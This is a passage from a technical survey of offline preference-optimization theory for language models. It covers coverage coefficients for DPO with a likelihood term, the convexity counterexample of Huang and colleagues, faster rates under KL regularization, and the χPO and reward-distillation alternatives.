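No policy can lose more than r_max, so the theorem's bound rules out nothing at r_max = 5 or 10. At r_max = 1, where losses range from 0 to 1, it rules out only those above 0.69, and lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 2.9 million pairs. Using the exact slope reduces the growth from roughly e^(2r_max) to e^r_max, the same rate as κ in the bound of Zhan and colleagues.

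Setting ι = 10 is also a favorable assumption. For a linear reward with d adjustable weights, log 𝒩 is roughly d·log(1/ε), or about 14d here, so ι = 10 corresponds to about seven weights. With 4,096 weights, typical of the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, ι is about 240 and the bound at r_max = 1 is about 17. This is an upper estimate, because counting weights may overstate how many distinct reward models a network can effectively represent.

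Poor coverage loosens the bound more when η is chosen without knowing C. At C = 10, the factor C² + 1 is 101, and the bound rises from 0.69 at C = 1 to about 35. Someone who knew C could make η ten times smaller, and the bound would then rise only tenfold. The hard uncertainty set of Zhan and colleagues gives a bound proportional to C without requiring C to be known. The fixed penalty on misfit is easier to implement, but its guarantee worsens faster as coverage declines.

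The KL term can matter too. If π_cp always gives the same response to a given prompt, and the reference policy gives that response a log-probability of −50, the term adds 50/√60,000, or about 0.2. For a long response with a log-probability of −500, it adds about 2.

The soft objective also weakens the guarantee that the learned policy does no worse than the baseline. When π_cp is the baseline, C is zero, but the misfit term remains. In the example with r_max = 1, the learned policy could therefore fall short of the baseline by 0.35, plus the KL term. With the hard set, the corresponding shortfall is zero whenever the set contains the true reward.

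### Coverage when the baseline is the preferred responses

When the baseline consists of preferred responses, the numerator of C pairs a response from π_cp with a preferred response. Liu and colleagues argue that the data are adequate if the preferred responses cover π_cp, even though each pair in the dataset contains only one preferred response. The rejected responses need not cover π_cp, they reason, because the theorem concerns pairs before anyone labels them. If the two responses are similar enough in quality that either could win, both positions contain responses of the preferred kind.

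A calculation supports this conclusion when both responses are drawn independently from one distribution μ. The preferred response can be y only if at least one of the two responses is y, so the preferred distribution gives y probability at most 2μ(y). Suppose π_cp gives every response at most c times the probability that the preferred distribution does. Then any pair of responses is at most 4c times as likely when drawn from π_cp and π_base as it is in the dataset. C² cannot exceed the largest such ratio, so it is at most 4c.

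Developers often build pairs differently. Pang and colleagues, for example, always paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The ratio of distributions is then infinite for a policy that answers correctly, because no pair contains two correct solutions, but the coefficient based on reward gaps can still be small. Suppose half the pairs compare a good response a with a bad response w, the other half compare another good response b with w, and w always loses. The preferred responses are then a and b in equal shares. For the policy that always gives a, C is 1, because the comparisons with w indirectly determine the gap between a and b.

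The coefficient can be small even for a response that appears in no pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy and rewards that are linear in the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the true rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the dataset compares only responses 1 and 2. Moving from 1 to 2 changes the features exactly as moving from 2 to 3 does, so the comparisons also show that response 3 is better than response 2. With β = 0.1, the correct KL-penalized policy gives response 3 about 67% of the time, so the probabilities of both observed responses should fall, from 33% each to 9% and 24%.

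For the policy that always gives response 3, C is about 1.5 with the preferred responses as the baseline. The theorem therefore allows the learner to find a response outside the data if the reward is linear in these features. Because of the NLL term, the DPO+NLL solution with η = 0.01 gives response 3 only about 56% of the time, even with unlimited comparisons. This effect disappears as η approaches zero, and the theorem prescribes shrinking η toward zero as the dataset grows.

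### New prompts

Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to prompts from a distribution d₁ other than the training distribution d₀. If no prompt is more than C_∞ times as common under d₁ as under d₀, the loss on the new prompts is at most C_∞ times the original bound. A benchmark that draws evenly from 1% of the training distribution has C_∞ = 100, so keeping the same bound requires roughly 10,000 times as many pairs. If d₁ includes a prompt that never occurs under d₀, C_∞ is infinite.

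The comparison policy has to be the one that gives the best response to every prompt. Against that policy, the loss on each prompt is zero or positive, so changing the mixture of prompts multiplies the average loss by at most C_∞. With other comparison policies, positive and negative losses can cancel. Suppose one beats the learned policy by 0.5 on half the training prompts and loses by 0.5 on the rest. The average loss is zero, but it rises to 0.5 on a new set drawn only from the prompts where the comparison policy is better. The corollary is therefore more demanding than the theorem, because the data have to cover the best responses, not just good ones.

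As evidence that the condition holds in practice, Liu and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to represent the training prompts and those of two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, as vectors of 1,536 numbers. They plotted these vectors along the two main axes of variation in the training prompts and concluded from the overlap that the condition approximately holds. This evidence is weak because prompts that overlap on these two axes can differ on the others. Even where the prompts do overlap, a kind of prompt can be much more common in a benchmark than in the training data.

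### The guarantee for linear rewards

Mei and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for their version of the loss. They assume a linear reward θᵀφ(x,y) with d features, where each feature vector has length at most 1 and both the true and the learned weights have length at most B. They measure loss on the KL-penalized objective, relative to its optimal policy π*. As before, z is the difference in features within a pair and φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of a policy's responses. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ plus 1/N times the identity matrix. With α = √N, the loss is, up to a constant factor, at most

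(1/√N)·[c₁·‖φ̄(π*)‖_Σ⁻¹ + c₂],

where

c₁ = e^B·(√(d + log(1/δ)) + M) + B,
c₂ = e^B·M² + B·M + 1,
M = ‖φ̄(π̂) − φ̄(π_cal)‖_Σ⁻¹.

The factor ‖φ̄(π*)‖_Σ⁻¹ measures single-policy coverage, much as in the linear bound of Zhu and colleagues. But M depends on the learned policy π̂, and it is large if training moves π̂ away from the calibration policy π_cal in a direction that the pairs rarely cover. Before training, M can be bounded only through coverage of all feature directions, which gives M² ≤ 4/(λ + 1/N), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of zzᵀ. If the pairs never cover some direction, λ is zero and the bound is 4N. The term M²/√N could then grow with the dataset instead of shrinking, so the guarantee does not depend on single-policy coverage alone.

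The dependence on π̂ seems to come from the proof rather than the method. Liu and colleagues' argument also applies to bounded linear rewards, where C is at most ‖φ̄(π_cp) − φ̄(π_base)‖_Σ⁻¹. This bound doesn't involve the learned policy. Since the two methods minimize the same loss except for the baseline, the single-policy guarantee should carry over to Mei and colleagues' method, with different constants.

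### What DPO needs without the likelihood term

Song and colleagues show that plain DPO needs data with much broader coverage. They study the KL-penalized objective and assume that π_ref generated the responses in the pairs. Their global coverage condition is all-policy coverage with a finite coefficient C_glo, so π_ref must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, C_glo exceeds 10^225.

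DPO needs this condition even when its implicit reward is accurate on responses from π_ref, with a mean squared error of at most some small ε_dpo and no unknown constant per prompt. If π_ref misses some responses entirely, a policy can satisfy this error bound and still have a penalized value of minus infinity.

The construction uses three responses, of which π_ref gives only the first two. It starts from the correct policy and lowers the implicit rewards of those two responses by √ε_dpo. In the simplest case, where the correct policy's normalizer is 1, setting √ε_dpo = 0.01 and β = 0.1 reduces both probabilities by about 9.5%, which leaves a probability of about 0.095 for the third response. Since π_ref never gives that response, the new policy's KL divergence from π_ref is infinite.

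The infinity arises only if a reference probability is exactly zero, which a language model's softmax does not produce. If π_ref gave the third response a probability of one in a million, that response would add only about 0.11 to the KL penalty. The weakness remains, however, because lowering both implicit rewards equally leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The NLL term rises by 0.1 on each pair, so it discourages shifting probability to other responses.

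Global coverage is also sufficient for DPO, with a loss of order C_glo·√ε_dpo. For classical RLHF, Song and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that requires coverage only of policies near π_ref. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the trained policy from π_ref is at most 2R′/β, so coverage matters only within that distance. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 20, which still allows individual responses to become hundreds of millions of times more likely. Song and colleagues conjecture that classical RLHF cannot achieve a useful guarantee under single-policy coverage because the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. They note that the explicit pessimism of Zhan and colleagues can, but it requires extra computation that the derivation of Liu and colleagues is meant to avoid.

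Song and colleagues instead propose adding a KL penalty to DPO and estimating it on new responses from the current policy, which need no preference labels. In their summarization experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

### Faster rates for the penalized reward

For plain average reward, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case, so the 1/√N rate of Liu and colleagues cannot be improved in general. The KL-penalized objective allows a faster rate. A policy π̂ has a loss of exactly β·KL(π̂‖π*) on that objective, where π* is the optimal penalized policy, by the same identity that gives the closed-form solution. Near π*, this divergence grows with the square of the reward error, so if the reward error shrinks as 1/√N, the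 loss can shrink as 1/N.

Earlier analyses of fixed datasets obtained this faster rate only under all-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, obtained it under single-policy coverage. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their method needs on the order of

D²·log 𝒩/(βε)

samples, where D² measures how far errors on the data can grow on the responses of π*. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the largest ratio of π* to π_ref, so some dependence on single-policy coverage is unavoidable.

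Zhao and colleagues' algorithm is explicitly pessimistic. It fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a penalty from each response's estimated reward that is larger when the data determine that reward less well, and then computes the KL-penalized policy in closed form. The main analysis assumes numerical rewards and data from π_ref, but they extend it to preference pairs with similar rates. Their result shows what pessimism can achieve, but they do not analyse the NLL term or prove the same guarantee for the DPO+NLL loss.

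This is consistent with the slower rate of Liu and colleagues. For fixed coverage and complexity, solving the formula for ε gives a loss of order 1/(βN), which is the fast rate when β is fixed. Liu and colleagues instead set β = 1/√N, which makes the loss of order 1/√N, because they target plain reward and a fixed penalty would keep the policy from reaching that target. The fast rate requires fewer samples only when β is larger than the accuracy ε. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 1/(βε) is 1,000, while 1/ε² is 10,000.

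Zhao and colleagues find that pessimism is unnecessary for some penalties other than the KL divergence. The KL divergence is one of a family of divergences, each defined by a convex function f. If f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below a positive constant, a simple method without pessimism reaches the fast rate whatever the coverage. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two distributions, has this property. The KL divergence lacks it because its function is x log x, where x is the ratio of policy to reference probability, and the curvature of that function, 1/x, approaches zero as x grows. The KL penalty is therefore weakest at the large ratios that accompany overoptimization.

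Two papers from 2026 extend these results. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* proves the 1/ε rate for a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the direction that appears in Mei and colleagues' method when the reference policy is the calibration policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for learning with the usual KL penalty.

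Changing the loss doesn't remove the need for coverage. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from a fixed set of N response pairs generated by the initial policy. For policies that multiply the initial probabilities by an exponential of a linear score with d weights, and then normalize, the worst-case KL(π*‖π̂) is at least of order C_*/N or 1/d², whichever is smaller. Here π* is the target policy, and C_* measures how much more the features vary in the target's responses than in the data. For large enough N, the error therefore can't shrink faster than 1/N. In their construction, C_* grows exponentially with the allowed distance between the initial policy's weights and the target's.

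Kim and colleagues contrast this with DPO that collects new comparisons from the current policy in each round. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy covers the target better than the last one, so the next batch is more informative. Estimating the weights to within ε then takes on the order of C_*·log(1/ε) pairs, compared with C_*/ε² when learning from the initial policy's responses. For C_* = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,600 pairs against 10 million, ignoring constants. The experiments of Pang and colleagues fit this pattern, since generating new solutions for a second round raised accuracy more than doubling the number of pairs in the first round did.

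## The convexity objection of July 2024

The guarantee for DPO+NLL depends on exchanging the maximum and the minimum, which requires the class of reward models to be convex, or at least convex-like. In July 2024, Huang and colleagues objected that language models do not meet this condition. They constructed a small problem in which the class is not convex and DPO+NLL fails, even though the true reward is in the class and the data cover the comparison policy well. There is a version of the problem for every dataset size N, and the possible shortfall in reward does not shrink as N grows.

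### Two reward models and two rare responses

The problem has two equally common prompts and four possible responses. The reward class contains only two models, r₁ and r₂, and r₁ is the true reward. They agree on the first prompt and differ only in which rare response they favour on the second:

| Response | Reference probability | Prompt 1, both models | Prompt 2, r₁ (true) | Prompt 2, r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
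| a₀ | 1/2 | ζ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2N) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2N) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (N − 2)/(2N) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here ζ is a small positive number that matters only when β is large. The policy class contains only the optimal KL-penalized policy for each reward model. The comparison policy always answers a₀. It never gives a response more than twice as often as π_ref does, so the data cover it very well.

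The dataset consists of N pairs drawn from π_ref. On average, only one response to the second prompt is a₁ or a₂, and when N is large, about 37% of datasets contain neither. In those datasets, the two reward models predict every comparison equally well, so both policies have the same DPO loss. The NLL term is also the same, because the policies differ only by swapping the probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and the baseline, which is π_ref in this example, gives those two responses equally often. The two policies therefore have the same total loss for every η, and Huang and colleagues assume that the learner picks the policy for r₂.

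Their proof gives such a dataset a probability of at least 6%. It mistakenly counts N sampled responses instead of the 2N in N pairs, but the corrected probability that neither rare response appears on either prompt, (1 − 1/N)^(2N), is still at least 1/16. The 37% is higher because it includes datasets with rare responses to the first prompt, which don't matter.

The result does not depend on breaking the tie against the learner. About another 37% of large datasets contain exactly one informative pair. In about 38% of these, or 14% of all datasets, the pair's outcome is misleading (for example, a₀ beats a₁), so r₂ fits the data strictly better than r₁. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the learner still picks r₂ in at least 32% of cases.

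### A loss that does not shrink

Huang and colleagues prove that when the learner picks r₂ and β is at most 1/(2 log N), it loses at least 1/16 relative to the comparison policy. The arithmetic is easy to check for N = 10,000, where the limit on β is about 0.054:

| β | Probability of a₂ on prompt 2 | Loss on prompt 1 | Loss on prompt 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearly 1 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
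| 0.0543 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.189 | 0.104 |

Liu and colleagues' theorem sets β = 1/√N, which is 0.01 here. With a penalty this weak, the policy for r₂ almost always answers the second prompt with a₂ and receives no reward, while a₀ would have received 0.5.

A larger β prevents this because the KL penalty then outweighs the mistaken reward for a₂. But it also keeps the policy close to π_ref even where the reward model is right. On the first prompt, a₀ is better than the other responses by ζ = log 2/(2 log N), or about 0.038, and a strong penalty stops the policy from choosing it reliably. For every β of at least 1/(2 log N), the loss is at least log 2/(16 log N), or about 0.005 for 10,000 pairs. Halving that lower bound requires squaring the number of pairs, to 100 million. Non-convexity doesn't cause this bias,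 since the two models agree on the first prompt, but the bias rules out a large β as a fix.

The max-min problem has a much better guarantee in the same example. The coverage coefficient C is zero because r₁ and r₂ predict the same improvement of a₀ over the baseline. With two reward models and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem limits the loss to about 0.17 for 10,000 pairs and 0.017 for a million. DPO+NLL loses 0.25 at either size far more often than the permitted 5%.

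The data are therefore enough to match a₀. Huang and colleagues also show that their own method, χ²-preference optimization, has a loss of order 1/√N in this example.

### Why the order matters

In the tied datasets, the max-min and min-max problems have different solutions. For N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the KL-penalized rewards on the second prompt are:

| Policy | If r₁ is true | If r₂ is true | Worst case |
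|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for r₁ (almost always a₁) | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Optimal for r₂ (almost always a₂) | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Max-min (a₀ 99.98% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The max-min policy has to do well under both reward models, so it avoids the rare responses and chooses a₀. In the min-max problem, the policy is chosen after the reward model, so it can pick the rare response that model scores highest, for a value of 0.90. Minimizing over reward models does not lower this value, because it is the same for both.

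DPO+NLL solves the min-max problem. Its policy is the best response to the chosen reward model r₂, but the least favourable model for that policy is r₁, under which the policy scores −0.10. Pessimism was meant to prevent this outcome, where a policy is optimal for one plausible reward model but unprotected against another.

Making the class convex would repair the example by adding the averages of r₁ and r₂. Their midpoint gives a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each on the second prompt. It fits the tied data as well as the original models do, but the best attainable value under it is only 0.49. Any positive η therefore favours the midpoint, and the midpoint's optimal policy is the max-min policy in the last row of the table. The larger class loosens the theorem's bound from 0.17 to about 0.33 for 10,000 pairs, since there are more reward models to rule out.

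### With preferred responses as the baseline

The objection also applies to the version Liu and colleagues use in their experiments, where the baseline is the preferred responses instead of π_ref. In a tied dataset, every preferred response to the second prompt is a₀ or a₃. Each has the same probability under both policies, so the NLL term is the same for both. The misleading single comparisons also have the same effect as before. If a₂ beats a₀, the NLL term makes the error worse, because a₂ is now a preferred response and training imitates it.

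The result would change slightly if the learner knew the exact distribution of preferred responses, as the theory assumes. Because a₁ is truly better than a₂, it wins more often, so the NLL term would break ties in favour of r₁. But a single misleading comparison would outweigh this advantage unless η exceeded about 3, and the theorem's value of η for 10,000 pairs is about 0.007. The learner would therefore still pick r₂ in at least about 14% of large datasets.

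### Averages of rewards and averages of policies

Liu and colleagues state their condition for the reward class, while Huang and colleagues speak of convexity in the policy class as well as in the reward class. The two are related through the closed-form solution. If r₃ = t·r₁ + (1 − t)·r₂, then

π_r₃(y|x) ∝ π_r₁(y|x)^t · π_r₂(y|x)^(1−t).

Averaging rewards therefore corresponds to taking a geometric average of the policies' probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one. This generally gives a different policy from an ordinary average of the probabilities, which is equivalent to choosing one of two policies at random and following it.

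In the counterexample, the geometric average of the two policies answers the second prompt with a₀ almost every time. Both policies make a₀ extremely unlikely, but each makes the other's most likely response even less likely. The ordinary average answers a₁ half the time and a₂ the other half. Convexity in the ordinary sense would not fix the problem here. If the policy class contained all ordinary averages but no geometric ones, then in a tied dataset with preferred responses as the baseline, every one of these averages would have the same loss, including the bad policy for r₂.

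Linear reward models have the property that the derivation needs, because the average of two linear rewards is also linear, with averaged weights. But their policies need not be closed under ordinary averages. For example, suppose the reference policy is uniform and there are three responses, with a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. One policy in the class mostly gives the first response and another mostly gives the third. Their ordinary average gives the second response less probability than either of the others, which no linear reward in that feature can produce.

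Consider tables of bounded rewards with a separate entry for every prompt and response. The set of all such tables is convex because averaging two of them entry by entry gives another table in the set. The set of all probability tables likewise contains every ordinary average of its members and, when the probabilities are positive, every geometric average. Tables of either kind are too large to build for language, and they do not generalize from one response to another.

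A neural network generalizes because many responses share the same weights, but this sharing usually makes the set of functions it can represent nonconvex. Consider a network with one input s and one hidden unit, which computes w·max(0, v·s). With w = 1, it represents max(0, s) when v = 1 and max(0, −s) when v = −1. The average of these two functions is |s|/2, which no choice of w and v can reproduce because it rises in both directions. Averaging the weights instead gives v = 0, which makes the output zero everywhere. A network with two hidden units can represent |s|/2, but it cannot represent some averages of its own functions. The sets of reward functions and policies that a language model of fixed size can represent are generally nonconvex too.

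Liu and colleagues also give the class of Lipschitz continuous functions, whose values change at a limited rate, as an example that meets their condition. The set of all functions with a given limit on that rate is convex, but a single network architecture can represent only some of these functions, and a subset of a convex set need not be convex. Enlarging the class to include all Lipschitz functions would greatly increase the complexity term in the bound, and the language model still could not represent most of the corresponding policies.

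### How far the objection reaches

Liu and colleagues explicitly list the condition as an assumption, and their corollary for the min-max problem applies only when it holds. Their introduction calls the requirements "mild regularity conditions", which is fair for linear rewards but not for the networks in their experiments. The December 2024 revision keeps the assumption and does not cite the counterexample.

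The objection does not affect the guarantee for the max-min problem, which holds for non-convex reward classes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not affect the guarantee in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, which assumes linear rewards, and these meet the convexity requirement. It does remove the guarantee for the policy that minimizes DPO+NLL when that policy comes from a neural network. The counterexample also shows that no proof could drop the convexity assumption without replacing it with another.

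The example is weaker evidence of how often DPO+NLL fails in practice, because it depends on a reference policy that changes with N so that the informative responses are always just rare enough to be missing or nearly missing. If π_ref were fixed at its N = 10,000 form, a dataset of a million pairs would contain about 100 informative comparisons, usually enough to identify r₁. Such dependence on N is normal in worst-case proofs. It also isn't far-fetched for language, because most individual responses are so unlikely that they will be missing from any dataset, though a model may still learn about them from similar ones.

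The policy class is also artificially small and omits π_ref, where real training starts. Adding π_ref as a third candidate would not prevent the learner's failure in the example with the theorem's η, because π_ref fits the many comparisons between a₀ and a₃ worse than the other two policies do. But a large network offers far more alternatives, and some may come close to the missing average. How closely a network can approximate such an average near the solutions that training finds is an empirical question that the counterexample does not address. The counterexample also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

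### Why the optimistic version needs no convexity

Huang and colleagues found their result surprising because a nearly identical loss works without convexity when the learner can collect new data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, had proved this in May 2024. In each round, their learner draws one response from the current policy and another from π_ref, obtains a preference between them, and minimizes

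(summed DPO loss) + α·Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum runs over the responses ỹ drawn from π_ref so far. This is the sign reversal described earlier, with π_ref as the calibration policy.

Reversing the sign changes the structure of the optimization. Let S_r(π) be the KL-penalized improvement of π over the baseline under reward model r. The two problems are

pessimistic: min over r of [L(r) + η·max over π of S_r(π)],
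optimistic: min over r of [L(r) − η·max over π of S_r(π)].

Subtracting a maximum is the same as minimizing the negative, so the optimistic problem is a joint minimization of L(r) − ηS_r(π) over r and π, and the order of the two minimizations does not matter. The order does matter in the pessimistic problem, where the reward model is chosen to minimize the objective and the policy to maximize it.

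The proof by Xie and colleagues also avoids the exchange. Let J_β be the KL-penalized value, π* its optimal policy, and r̂ the implicit reward of a policy π. They show that

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β·E_ref[log π − log π*] + E_π[r̂ − r*] − E_ref[r̂ − r*],

where E_ref and E_π are averages over responses from π_ref and from π. The optimistic term in the loss keeps the first part small. Since π* belongs to the policy class, the learner's choice must have a loss at least as low as that of π*, so it cannot give the reference responses a much higher likelihood unless it fits the data better. The rest is the error of the implicit reward on the policy's own responses, relative to its error on reference responses. The learner gets preference labels on exactly these two kinds of response in each round, so the error cannot stay large for many rounds. Nowhere does the argument need an average of two reward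 models.

The same identity holds for a fixed dataset, but no new labels arrive to correct errors like the one in the counterexample, where r₂ overestimates a₂ by 1 on the second prompt. An online learner that started with the policy for r₂ would give a₂ on that prompt and compare it with reference responses. A few dozen of these comparisons would usually show that r₁ fits better, and the learner would then switch to a₁, the best response.

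Xie and colleagues instead assume that the policy class contains π*, that the log ratios between its policies and π_ref are bounded, and that the class has a small coverability coefficient, C_cov. To compute C_cov, one finds the distribution of responses that best covers all the policies in the class at once, then takes the largest ratio of any policy's probability to that distribution's. For the two policies in the counterexample, an even mixture gives a coefficient of at most 2, while the corresponding ratio to π_ref is nearly 20,000 for 10,000 pairs. After T rounds, the best policy's penalized loss is of order √(C_cov/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the rewards.

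This result depends on how the responses are sampled. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when β is small, even if π_ref has good coverage.

The guarantee does not require convexity, but the loss may still be hard to minimize without it. For linear rewards, the DPO+NLL loss is convex in the weights, so training can find its minimum reliably. Reversing the sign of the likelihood term makes the loss non-convex even for linear rewards, and Xie and colleagues expect optimization to become harder as β approaches zero.

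## Pessimistic methods that drop the convexity condition, 2024 to 2026

Huang and colleagues proposed χ²-preference optimization (χPO) as a replacement for DPO+NLL in the same paper as their counterexample. Its pessimism comes from the penalty that ties the policy to the reference policy. It has no likelihood term and does not require exchanging the maximum and minimum. Other researchers have tried explicit reward models, ensembles of policies and conformal prediction. Some of these methods avoid the convexity condition, but they need other assumptions or more computation.

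### A different link between probability and reward

Let ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its reference probability. DPO uses β log ρ as the implicit reward. χPO uses

β(ρ + log ρ)

and limits the margin between the two responses in a pair to the range from −2r_max to 2r_max. The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO.

The extra ρ has a large effect only when a response becomes more likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. To reach a margin of 1.8, DPO has to make the preferred response about 66 million times more likely than under the reference policy, while χPO has to make it 16 times more likely.

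The new link comes from adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. The χ² divergence is half the average of (ρ − 1)² over responses from π_ref. The derivation then follows DPO's, with ρ + log ρ in place of log ρ. The KL penalty is still needed because, with a χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and the reward can't then be recovered from the ratio. Any positive weight on the KL penalty prevents this and gives the same guarantee.

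The earlier example with responses a, b and c shows the difference. Suppose a reward model correctly gives a and b rewards of 1 and 0.5 but mistakenly gives c, the worst response, a reward of 2. With β = 0.1, the optimal policies give c this often:

| Reference probability of c | KL penalty | KL plus χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 81% | 0.1% |

In the second row, a and b share the remaining reference probability equally. If c is rare enough under the reference policy, the KL penalty allows it to become up to about 44,000 times more likely. With rewards between 0 and r_max, the χ² penalty limits the increase to a factor of roughly 1 + r_max/β. The rarer a response is under π_ref, the less probability the policy can give it, however high its estimated reward.

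### Why the squared ratio tracks uncertainty

If π_ref wrote the responses in the dataset, rare responses are also those with the least data. Let e be the error in a response's estimated reward, measured relative to other responses from π_ref, and let ε be the root-mean-square error on responses from π_ref. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error on another policy's responses:

E_π|e| = E_ref[ρ|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[ρ²]) · √(E_ref[e²]) = √C̄_π · ε.

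Here C̄_π is the average of ρ over responses from π. It is a milder coverage coefficient than the largest ratio, and it equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, so the χ² penalty measures how much the reward error can grow when the policy changes.

The KL divergence can stay small despite this growth. Suppose a policy follows π_ref 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular response whose probability under π_ref is one in a million. Its KL divergence from π_ref is about 0.08, but C̄_π is about 101, so the average error on its responses could be ten times the error on the data.

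Huang and colleagues use this inequality to show that χPO is pessimistic. They first prove that the learned policy π̂ is optimal for the penalized objective under its own implicit reward. The reward error can inflate the value of π̂ by at most about ε√C̄, where C̄ is its coverage coefficient, while the χ² penalty subtracts about βC̄/2. The difference is never more than ε²/(2β), however large C̄ is, so the only coverage term left in the bound is that of the comparison policy π_cp. DPO+NLL gets the same kind of cancellation from the worst-case reward model, so its proof needs the exchange.

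### The guarantee and its assumptions

With high probability, the loss in true average reward relative to any comparison policy is at most of order

s√C̄_cp + βC̄_cp + s²/β,

where C̄_cp is the coverage coefficient of π_cp and

s = V·e^(2r_max)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/N).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V limits how far the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt can differ. Setting β = s/√C̄_cp gives a loss of order s√C̄_cp. Someone who does not know the coverage can set β = s, which gives a loss of order sC̄_cp. When C̄_cp = 100, this second bound is ten times larger than the first. Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

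The policy class no longer has to be convex, but it must contain the optimal policy for the new penalty under the true reward, and V must be finite. On the counterexample's prompt where the two reward models disagree, the wrong model does little harm to χPO. With N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the resulting policy gives the rare bad response about 0.24% of the time and loses about 0.001, whereas DPO+NLL loses 0.5.

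The limit V is a strong assumption because it also applies to responses outside the data. Huang and colleagues note that clipping can control it, but the clipping in the loss affects only the responses in the pairs. If training made some unseen response a million times more likely at β = 0.1, V would be at least about 100,000 and the bound would be useless. χPO also doesn't directly protect against a falling likelihood, as the NLL term does. In the earlier example where both log-probabilities fell, to −60 and −80, its loss is still about 0.15, the same as DPO's.

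C̄ is also less flexible than the coverage coefficient that Liu, Lu and colleagues use for DPO+NLL. Their coefficient can be small even for responses missing from the data, but C̄ depends only on probabilities. If π_cp always gives one particular response with a reference log-probability of −50, C̄ is about 5 × 10²¹. The guarantee is more useful when π_cp draws eight responses from π_ref and gives the best one. It then never gives a response more than eight times as often as π_ref does, so C̄ is at most 8.

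Both methods also depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough when preferences may be cyclic, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a. The goal in this setting is a policy that no other policy beats on average. They construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, but no algorithm can reliably find a nearly unbeatable policy in both, however large the dataset. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee for general preferences, but the guarantee requires broader coverage.

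### Summarization results for χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarization dataset, using a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates with standard errors over three training runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
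| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The methods show no clear difference at the usual setting of one pass with β = 0.05. χPO tolerates a weak penalty and long training much better, though it also lost quality after four passes at β = 0.05. It stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β. These results support the theory's prediction about KL regularization, but they can't show whether χPO is better than DPO+NLL, which the comparison did not include.

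### Families of explicit reward models

Another way to be pessimistic is to keep separate reward models and use their disagreement. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit a reward model r to the comparisons and then train the policy to reproduce its reward gaps. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

[(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) − β(log ρ₁ − log ρ₂)]²,

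where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two probability ratios. When a pair has only one label, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin. Distillation instead has a finite target. For a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the difference between the two log ratios should be 20, and a larger difference raises the loss again.

To allow for errors in r, Fisch and colleagues replace the single reward model with a family that is likely to contain a good one. If the baseline is π_ref, the value gap derived earlier equals β·KL(π_ref‖π_r). So when the reward model is chosen before the policy, the least favourable model in the family is the one whose optimal policy makes the reference model's responses most likely. This criterion is again a likelihood term, so Huang and colleagues count the method among those that need convexity.

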